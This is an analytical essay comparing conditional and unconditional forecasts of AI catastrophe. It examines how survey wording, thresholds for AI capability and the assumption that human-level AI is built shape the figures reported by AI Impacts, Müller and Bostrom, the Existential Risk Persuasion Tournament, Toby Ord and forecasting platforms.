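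Neither version includes the assumption that anyone builds AGI, so the new clause can raise the answer in two ways. Unrestrained companies are more likely to build transformative AI, and what they build may be more dangerous. If the clause raised someone's probability that transformative AI is built from 60% to 80%, and their probability of catastrophe if it is built from 20% to 30%, their answer would double from 12% to 24%, ignoring the residual risk.

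The respondents attended a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin questioned and challenged him for about 35 more before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people who answered both. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% after it. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 moved up and nobody moved down. None of the 10 self-described experts moved up.

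In the 2023 survey the researchers' median answer to the original question was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. Even before the talk, the Harvard audience was far above that. It's tempting to credit the new clause, but the two groups differed in too many other ways:

- The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title.
- The researchers typed in a number, while the audience picked from a list in which five of the seven ranges start at 20% or higher.
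- More than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys.

Kestin and Soares make most of these points and say only that the clause may have pushed answers up. The change in answers during the event doesn't isolate the clause's effect, because the question included the clause both times. A survey could measure that effect by randomly giving half of its respondents the question without the clause.

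### Business as usual

An assumption that nobody changes course is broader, since developers and safety researchers can change what they do without outside intervention. The philosopher Toby Ord has given figures with and without it. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, counting all causes, of which AI was the largest. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that people often mistake this for a business-as-usual estimate, which would be about one in three. The one in six is lower because he expects people to respond as the dangers become impossible to ignore. He compared business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets, and said that humanity will probably take one out and could take out both if it organized itself well enough.

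Ord chose one in six as the main estimate partly because it is "quite hard to define business as usual". The phrase could mean that conditions stay as they are now or that current trends continue. If spending on safety research has been growing by 20% a year, for instance, it would stay flat under the first reading but grow about 38-fold in twenty years under the second.

Christiano faced the same problem when readers asked about a world that makes no effort to avoid AI takeover. Christiano put the probability of takeover by systems that humans build at 15% with realistic efforts and about 50% with none. If nobody ever made any effort, Christiano thought eventual takeover would be perhaps 80–90% likely. But Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, since companies would fix some of the problems just to make a good product. It is also a more pessimistic assumption than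 Ord's business as usual, which includes the efforts people are already making.

Such figures are vague, but they let someone choosing between policies compare the risk under each, which an overall forecast doesn't. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky objects to asking for a single number because "you want action-conditional doom", the risk given what people do. Ord made a similar point when he suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure, because humanity could remove roughly that much risk by acting well. For comparing policies, the supposition has to be causal, as in P(C | do(T)), because a policy may also be evidence about the kind of world that adopts it.

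### How capable the AI has to be

These forecasters also set different thresholds for how capable the AI must be. The Future Fund required AI with the economic effect of a cheap replacement for any worker, Christiano required AI that makes human labour obsolete, and Yudkowsky and Soares required AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. AI that meets a higher threshold is less likely to be built, but the probability of catastrophe if it is built is usually higher.

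Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Transformative AI arrives in 700 of them, human-level AI in 600 of those 700, and superintelligence in 400 of those 600. AI causes a catastrophe in 120 of the 400 futures with superintelligence, 10 of the 200 that stop at human-level AI, 2 of the 100 that stop at transformative AI, and 3 of the 300 without transformative AI.

| Threshold | Chance of arrival | Conditional figure | Residual risk | Unconditional figure |
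|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 70% | 18.9% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Human-level AI | 60% | 21.7% | 1.3% | 13.5% |
| Superintelligence | 40% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 13.5% |

The forecaster's beliefs and the unconditional figure are the same in every row. The conditional figure still rises from about 19% to 30%, because each higher threshold excludes futures in which the AI is less capable and less dangerous. Those futures and the few catastrophes in them then count toward the residual risk, so that rises too.

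The conditional figure can fall instead if the worst danger comes early. Superintelligence arrives only in futures that have survived human-level AI, and by then, as Kraus suggests, people may have had frightening warnings and years of practice with weaker systems. Suppose human-level AI caused a catastrophe in 70 of the 200 futures that never reach superintelligence, perhaps by setting off a war that ended further development. The conditional figure for human-level AI would then be 31.7%, higher than the 30% for superintelligence.

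## Surveys that tell respondents to assume human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey with a question that later surveys kept almost word for word. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and got 170 responses. For that question, respondents had to assume "that such HLMI will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". HLMI had its older meaning here, a machine that can do most human jobs. The percentages respondents gave the worst option are conditional on HLMI existing, with no deadline for either its arrival or the catastrophe.

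The mean for existential catastrophe was 18%, but the four groups in the survey disagreed a lot.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| People at two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
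| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so attendees knew who was asking and were much more likely to reply. Attendees made up about a third of those invited but two thirds of those who answered. If everyone invited had answered and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

It's also a little unclear what AI the respondents had in mind. They had just answered a question about how soon HLMI would lead to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median answer was a 75% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom present the 18% under the heading of superintelligence, although they asked only about HLMI. Some respondents were probably judging superintelligence, a higher threshold.

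The survey also gives some idea of how many respondents doubted that HLMI would ever be built. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist if science continued without major disruption, and they offered a "never" box. For 90%, 28 people (16.5%) ticked the box, so they thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would never come. Seven people ticked it for 50%, and two for 10%. If the rest all named a year, and each person's probability was the lowest that their answers allow, the average probability that HLMI would ever exist was about 82%. Müller and Bostrom were therefore asking most of these respondents to assume something they already thought very likely.

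Other audiences have been more doubtful. Müller and Bostrom also report a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 50 of 123 people said machines would never be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. That is a harder test than doing most jobs, but being told to assume such machines exist would have required two fifths of the respondents to suppose something they thought impossible.

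### The question from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, put nearly the same question to authors from leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It used the newer, stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task, and relabelled the worst option "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median answer for that option was 5% in all three surveys. The mean was 14% in 2022 (559 answers) and 9% in 2023 (2,704 answers). Müller and Bostrom's 18% is also a mean, so it should be compared with these means.

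A median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle gave 5%, not that 5% of researchers expect extinction. It can stay the same while opinions at the extremes change a great deal. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of respondents who thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median may also have stayed at 5% partly because 5% is a convenient number for a risk that is small but worth mentioning. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine learning authors, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which the median for the worst outcome was lower, at 2%.

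The worst outcome is only part of what respondents expected. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the whole distribution:

| Long-run impact, assuming HLMI exists | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

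The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were much less worried than the AGI group, but the 2023 survey found little difference between highly cited researchers and respondents overall. In that survey, 57.8% of all respondents and 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%.

It isn't clear why the mean fell from 14% to 9% in one year. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but authors from the original two answered much like everyone else. AI Impacts also changed the question order, so that half of the 2023 respondents rated their concern about eleven problems, such as misinformation and inequality, before reaching the question about HLMI. Rating these problems first may have made extinction seem more remote, or reminded people of outcomes that are bad but not extremely bad.

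AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and promised in its *FAQ*, a post from October 2025, to publish the results soon. They were still unpublished in March 2026, when the creator of a bet on the median answer extended its deadline to wait for them, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024).

The best figures from this series are three years old, and opinion may well have moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one. The two surveys asked different questions, and even a real shift would be hard to interpret. A researcher might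 come to favour a slowdown because advanced AI seems more dangerous, which would raise their probability of catastrophe assuming human-level AI, or only because it seems closer, which need not.

### The same researchers without the assumption

At the end of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, and this time it didn't tell anyone to assume that HLMI will exist. It had added these questions to check whether people were counting much milder disasters as "extremely bad". Each respondent in 2023 got one of three versions at random:

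- The *general* version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The *loss-of-control* version asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same outcome.
- The *100-year* version repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years".

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
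|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The general version is unconditional, so its answers should normally be lower than those to the conditional question if both cover the same outcomes.

The medians are consistent with this. If a researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely to arrive, and puts the risk at 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, their unconditional figure is 4.6%, which nearly everyone would enter as 5%. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two kinds of question as close, which is true of the medians.

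The means are another matter, because 16.2% is far above 9%. Suppose that both questions describe the same catastrophe and that every respondent thinks HLMI is 90% likely to arrive. The law of total probability then gives, with r for the average residual risk:

0.162 = 0.90 × 0.09 + 0.10 × r

r = (0.162 − 0.081) / 0.10 = 0.81

The researchers would have to believe that AI has an 81% chance of causing a catastrophe even if nobody ever builds HLMI, which is nine times the risk they gave for a world with HLMI. Assuming a different probability that HLMI is built doesn't make the implied beliefs plausible.

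| Chance that HLMI arrives | Residual risk needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 153% (impossible) |

If the probability of HLMI is above about 92%, no residual risk is high enough to reconcile the two means. However unlikely HLMI is, the residual risk must be at least 16.2%, well above 9%.

Averaging over many people doesn't explain the discrepancy. Any respondent who thinks AI is at least as dangerous with HLMI as without it should give an unconditional figure no higher than their conditional one. If every respondent did so, the unconditional mean would also be no higher than the conditional mean. Chance is also a poor explanation, because AI Impacts randomly chose who got the general version. However scattered the 1,321 answers were, the standard error of their mean can't be much more than 1 percentage point, and the gap is 7.2 points.

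### Why the answers conflict

Respondents may have thought weaker AI was very dangerous, but it's hard to believe that many had this in mind. With a 90% chance of arrival, the 16.2% divides into 8.1 points from futures with HLMI and 8.1 points from futures without it, so AI would have to wipe out humanity in four in five of the futures without HLMI. Someone could believe this if they expected the catastrophe to happen before AI could do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, leaving nobody to build HLMI. The strict definition makes this more reasonable than it sounds, since an AI could be able to engineer a pandemic and still be worse than a human at plumbing.

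The two questions may instead describe different outcomes. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" gives extinction only as an example, so a respondent could also count a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war. That should raise the conditional figure, which makes the puzzle harder to explain. But the extinction questions include "disempowerment", which some people may not consider extremely bad. They might imagine people living comfortably in a world run by machines and rate that outcome "on balance bad" or even "neutral".

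This is a possible but strained explanation for the gap. If the chance of arrival is 90% and the residual risk 1%, an unconditional mean of 16.2% requires a conditional mean of 17.9%, which is 8.9 points more than respondents gave. They put 18% on "on balance bad", so about half of that probability would have to be for disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability in the extinction questions is for literal extinction, but it suspects the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments.

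The format of the conditional question probably matters too. Respondents have to divide 100% among five options, so giving more to catastrophe leaves less for the others. The extinction questions require only one number. Someone with no idea might answer 50% to those, meaning "it could go either way", but put 20% on each of five options. If a quarter of respondents did this, the general mean would be 7.5 points higher than the conditional one, which is the whole gap. A quarter is a lot, but a smaller share could still explain much of the gap. This would also fit the results, where the means are far apart but the medians are equal, because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot without changing the median.

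The extinction question always came last, which may also have affected the answers. By then, about half of the respondents had read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Most of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and having just thought about it, they may have given higher answers. Because the order was fixed, comparing the extinction question with the HLMI question can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the wording. But the anonymised responses are public, and AI Impacts assigned most of its questions at random, so somebody could check whether the people who read Russell's argument gave higher figures than the people who didn't.

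Finally, many respondents may not have thought long about their answers. AI Impacts estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Sarma and colleagues note that answers to surveys like this one can change substantially with the framing. In the same survey, the predicted date for machines that can do all human *tasks* was about 70 years earlier than the date for machines that can do all human *jobs*, although the two are nearly the same achievement. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning.

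AI Impacts doubts that its respondents entered 5% when they meant a tiny probability. Someone who estimated one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. The researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This is a good reply to the claim that the numbers are high because respondents gave them little thought, but it doesn't show that the numbers are consistent with one another.

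Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the first can't be more probable than the second. Yet the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version of the question and 5% for the general version, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Neither version tells people to assume HLMI, so that assumption can't explain the difference. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to picture.

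Most of the 7.2-point gap therefore probably comes from wording, format and order, and little of it from what researchers believe about a world without HLMI. If HLMI had a 90% chance of arriving and the risk without it were 1%, dropping the assumption should lower the mean only from 9% to 8.2%. The general version's mean was nearly twice that. The difference between the two means therefore doesn't show how much the assumption affects researchers' estimates. A fair test would give half of the respondents the general version as it stands and the other half the same words after "assume that HLMI will at some point exist". AI Impacts didn't include such a pair of questions in 2022 or 2023.

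### Should a survey make people assume it?

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them are "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objects to questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He says almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions. He would rather see funding for research that carefully assesses each risk.

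Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. She doesn't think this question should replace every other, but that at least one survey should ask it. In the FAQ she adds that people have often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to disprove this.

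Grace's reply defends asking about extinction, but Dietterich also objects to having respondents assume human-level AI. Respondents can suppose that something will happen without believing it. It also isn't true that any result would be alarming. The question included two good outcomes, and the survey would have been reassuring if most respondents had put 0% on the worst outcome.

Dietterich does have a point, though. Respondents who doubt that human-level AI will be built can't express that doubt in their answers, so reporting those answers as their overall estimates of the risk misrepresents their views.

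The extinction questions partly fix this, because sceptics can answer them with a low number. If the assumption had produced most of the concern, the answers to these questions should have been much lower. Their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, and more people gave at least 10% than on the conditional question. The 5% in the headlines that Scientific American quotes therefore doesn't depend on the assumption, because the general version has the same median without it.

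Some respondents may still have assumed HLMI when they answered the extinction question at the end of the survey. All of them had been told to assume it earlier, and the phrase "future advanced AI systems" also suggests that such systems will be built. Asking some respondents the extinction question before any mention of HLMI would show how much the earlier instruction affects answers.

People who reject the assumption may also refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, which leaves their views out of the results. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers would find it easy to assume HLMI. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the subject only as the future of AI progress and paying respondents $50, but only 15% of the roughly 18,500 people it reached responded. About 15% of those who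 opened the survey left without answering anything.

A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. If it is true, they would be about 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts reached. Suppose they would all have given the worst outcome 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who did respond. Including everyone would then move the median to the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%, because only 42% of respondents gave a lower number. Refusals like Dietterich's would have to be considerably more common to change the median, though even at this rate they would lower the mean a little.

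Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asks about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and leaves unclear what the AI could do and when. The complaint about capabilities is a bit harsh when applied to the conditional question, which defines HLMI. But respondents are told only that HLMI will exist "at some point", so one may picture it arriving in ten years and another in two hundred, and their answers are averaged together.

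A survey could also drop both the assumption and the request for a probability. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and presents their answers as very different from concern about a long-term, existential threat. Those answers are compatible with a median of 5%, because someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely and a flood of misinformation is 95% likely may well name misinformation as their biggest worry. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, too, 86% of respondents said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the other ten problems listed. Answers to an open question show what is on researchers' minds, but they don't provide a conditional or unconditional probability.

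## Forecasts that count the chance it is never built

An unconditional probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 covers futures in which nobody builds transformative AI by then, as well as those in which somebody does.

### What the number includes

An invented forecaster considers 1,000 equally plausible futures.

| What happens by 2100 | Futures | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds transformative AI | 700 | 70 |
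| Nobody works out how to build it | 200 | 2 |
| Laws or a treaty stop it | 70 | 1 |
| Another disaster stops it | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 73 |

The unconditional figure is 7.3%, and the conditional figure is 70 in 700, or 10%.

Forecasters seldom publish these rows separately, but they do consider them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters predicted and debated threats to humanity in 2022, and each team wrote down its reasons. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes participants who thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and not just bigger models. In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar quotes a team that thought wars might halt progress, though the team added that an arms race could speed it up. The risk of war is not negligible, since the tournament's superforecasters,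 people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its regular panel gives a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government could impose such a restriction without stopping anyone from building a more capable system.

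The three catastrophes in the middle rows could come from AI weaker than AGI. Tournament participants suggested that armed forces might rely on AI they don't understand when planning for nuclear war, or that narrow systems running the energy or food supply might fail.

Safety work, by contrast, mainly reduces the number of futures in which AI causes a catastrophe (70), not the number in which transformative AI is built (700). If AI would cause a catastrophe in 140 of those 700 futures without any safety work, the unconditional probability would be 14.3% and the conditional probability 20%. A forecaster who expects a lot of useful safety work therefore gives lower values for both probabilities.

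*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) gives some idea of how much experts expect such work to help. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 2026). In a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5% (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so AI far short of transformative could cause one.

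### A conference in 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) provides an early figure of this kind. It reports an informal survey at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, where participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction by superintelligent AI was 5%. The median for superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, which suggests that participants expected few survivors if AI killed that many. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

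Deaths caused by weaker AI don't count here, so the residual risk is zero by definition, and the 5% is the chance that superintelligence arrives in time multiplied by the risk if it does. Sandberg and Bostrom published neither factor. A participant who thought superintelligence was 10% likely by 2100 and 50% likely to kill everyone if it arrived would have answered 5%, and so would one who thought it was certain to arrive and 5% likely to kill everyone. If a laboratory had then announced a superintelligence, the first participant's estimate would have risen to 50% and the second's would have stayed at 5%.

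Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, for instance, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. Counting those as zeros could only have lowered the medians.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of whom were AI specialists. Forecasts that run to 2100 can't be scored in time to reward participants, so the institute also asked them to predict each other's answers and rewarded the most accurate predictors.

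The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. The extinction figures are lower partly because killing almost everyone would be difficult. Some participants argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places, and one team pointed out that uncontacted tribes alone have about ten thousand members. Someone can therefore give a very low extinction figure while thinking that AGI is likely and quite dangerous.

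The institute asked for the risk assuming AGI only after the tournament, in a follow-up survey where it also asked for the chance of AGI by 2070. Seventy-eight superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. The institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The first row of the table repeats the tournament forecasts of those who took the follow-up, which were a little lower than those of tournament participants as a whole.

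| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Most of the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters remains when both assume AGI is built. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. Doubt that AGI will arrive lowers the superforecasters' estimate, but it is low mainly because they expect humanity to survive AGI if it comes, at least until 2100. Extending the deadline to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate and barely changes the experts'.

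The 1% may overstate the risk superforecasters see from AI, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster also put extinction from *all* causes by 2100 at 1%. Hadshar writes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast when they assume AGI, but this compares extinction caused by AI with extinction from any cause. The comparison could exaggerate the effect of the assumption, though it still has some value because people who had just read an instruction to assume AGI were probably thinking mostly of AI.

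The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the risk lies in futures without AGI by 2070. For the AI experts, 20% × 6% is 1.2 percentage points. That leaves 0.8 of their 2 points for the other 80% of futures, where the risk is therefore 1%. The same calculation for superforecasters leaves 0.095 of their 0.225 points. In both groups, about two fifths of the total risk comes from futures without AGI by 2070. Not all of this is residual risk, since AGI could arrive in 2080 and cause extinction by 2090. Medians from separate questions also don't combine exactly, and if the 1% and 6% risks given AGI by 2070 include other causes of extinction, the leftover share should be larger.

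A reader has to choose among several arrival estimates. During the tournament, forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. In the follow-up, however, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. They gave "transformative AI" a 3.8% chance by 2070, but the institute used that term for a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. A system could easily satisfy Bostrom before it replaced every worker or caused that much growth. The number of respondents also differed, and only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question.

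It's too early to say which group's risk figures deserve more trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, didn't materially change either group's views. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-run risk estimates are credible.

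### A survey of AI safety leaders

People who work on these risks full-time give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

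The question doesn't name AI as the cause, so the 25% covers all causes. One respondent put most of their probability on the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI probably accounts for most of the total in a group like this, but the exact share can't be worked out from the answers. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. Some wouldn't count a future in which AIs are in charge but human values survive. One put extinction below 10% but gave disempowerment a significant chance.

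The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent thought AGI 50% likely by 2033, and earlier dates were weakly correlated with higher risk estimates. The organisers didn't ask for the chance that AGI never arrives.

The dates still limit how far apart the two kinds of figure can be. The latest 50% date anyone gave was 2045, so every respondent thought AGI at least 50% likely by then. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100 can therefore at most double a respondent's probability of extinction or disempowerment. The median without that assumption was 25%, so the median with it can't be above 50%, and it should be at least 25% if AGI adds to the danger. It is probably close to 25%, because someone who expects AGI around 2033 is unlikely to give it much chance of failing to arrive by 2100. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving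 by then, assuming it arrives would raise 25% to at most about 28%.

Several readers criticised the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. This reader estimated that the cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser acknowledged the selection and called it fair for an event about existential risk, but said the results showed a wide range of views. Another reader pointed out that selection affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive as well as estimates of risk, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. This matters especially for an unconditional figure, which the missing people's doubts about AGI's arrival would have lowered.

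### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely it is that by 2100 there will be a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

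These figures are conditional on the pace of progress up to 2030. The 2% is not the risk that would remain without transformative AI, because AI that is still only an assistant in 2030 could become transformative by 2050. But if moderate progress carries an intermediate risk, the experts' unconditional figure should fall between those for slow and rapid progress. In 2025 the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030 and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. Using those shares as probabilities gives an unconditional figure of roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is crude because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Readers raised that objection when the institute first reported the shares as probabilities, and the institute corrected its wording.

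The panel had answered a question about the arrival of AGI a few weeks earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The panel's risk estimates assume a pace of progress, not the arrival of AGI, so one cannot simply multiply them by the chance of arrival.

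Forecasting platforms usually ask when AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as separate questions, which different groups of people answer. By October 2025, 76 people had answered the 2024 Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and the community forecast was 2%. On another Metaculus question, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will be announced, and their median in July 2026 was November 2030. If the first group expected general AI as soon as the second group did, doubt about whether it will arrive could explain little of the 2% figure.

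*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which assumes AGI is built, also had a community estimate of 2%, from 142 forecasters. The two figures are hard to compare directly because the unconditional question covers the whole period up to 2100, while this one covers only the five years after AGI and would resolve "no" if even a few thousand people survived.

The platform's figures are sometimes inconsistent. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima posted in 2017, covers every cause and stood at 1%, below the 2% for AI alone. Rounding and the difference between "fewer than 5,000" and "none" might just explain this, but it's more likely that different people answered the two questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a larger inconsistency in earlier figures, where one question put extinction by 2100 at 0.3% and a related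 series implied a 12% chance of a population drop of more than 95%.

A single community figure can also obscure a split between two groups of forecasters. In January 2025, when lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% but a mean of 19.1%. If each forecaster counted equally, the higher half of the forecasts must have averaged about 38%.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that nobody can collect on a winning bet on extinction, so traders have a reason to bet against it whatever they believe. This should push prices down. Yet James Dillard's market on Manifold, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", was at 14% in June 2026, seven times the Metaculus figure, with 814 traders.

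## Multiplying a conditional figure by the chance of arrival

Multiplying the probability of AI catastrophe if transformative AI is built, P(C | T), by the probability that it is built, P(T), gives most of the unconditional probability. By the law of total probability, the product leaves out only the risk of AI catastrophe if transformative AI isn't built. Finding two compatible estimates is harder than multiplying them, because published ones often describe different AI systems or come from different people.

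### Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about one in ten over the next century. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task have about a one in two chance of arriving in that time. In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he gave the other factor as well. If such AI arrives, he thought humanity had an 80% chance of getting through the transition still in charge of its future. The product is:

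0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

So Ord's one in ten is an unconditional figure, and his conditional figure was one in five. Quoting one in ten as the risk *if* people build such AI halves his conditional estimate.

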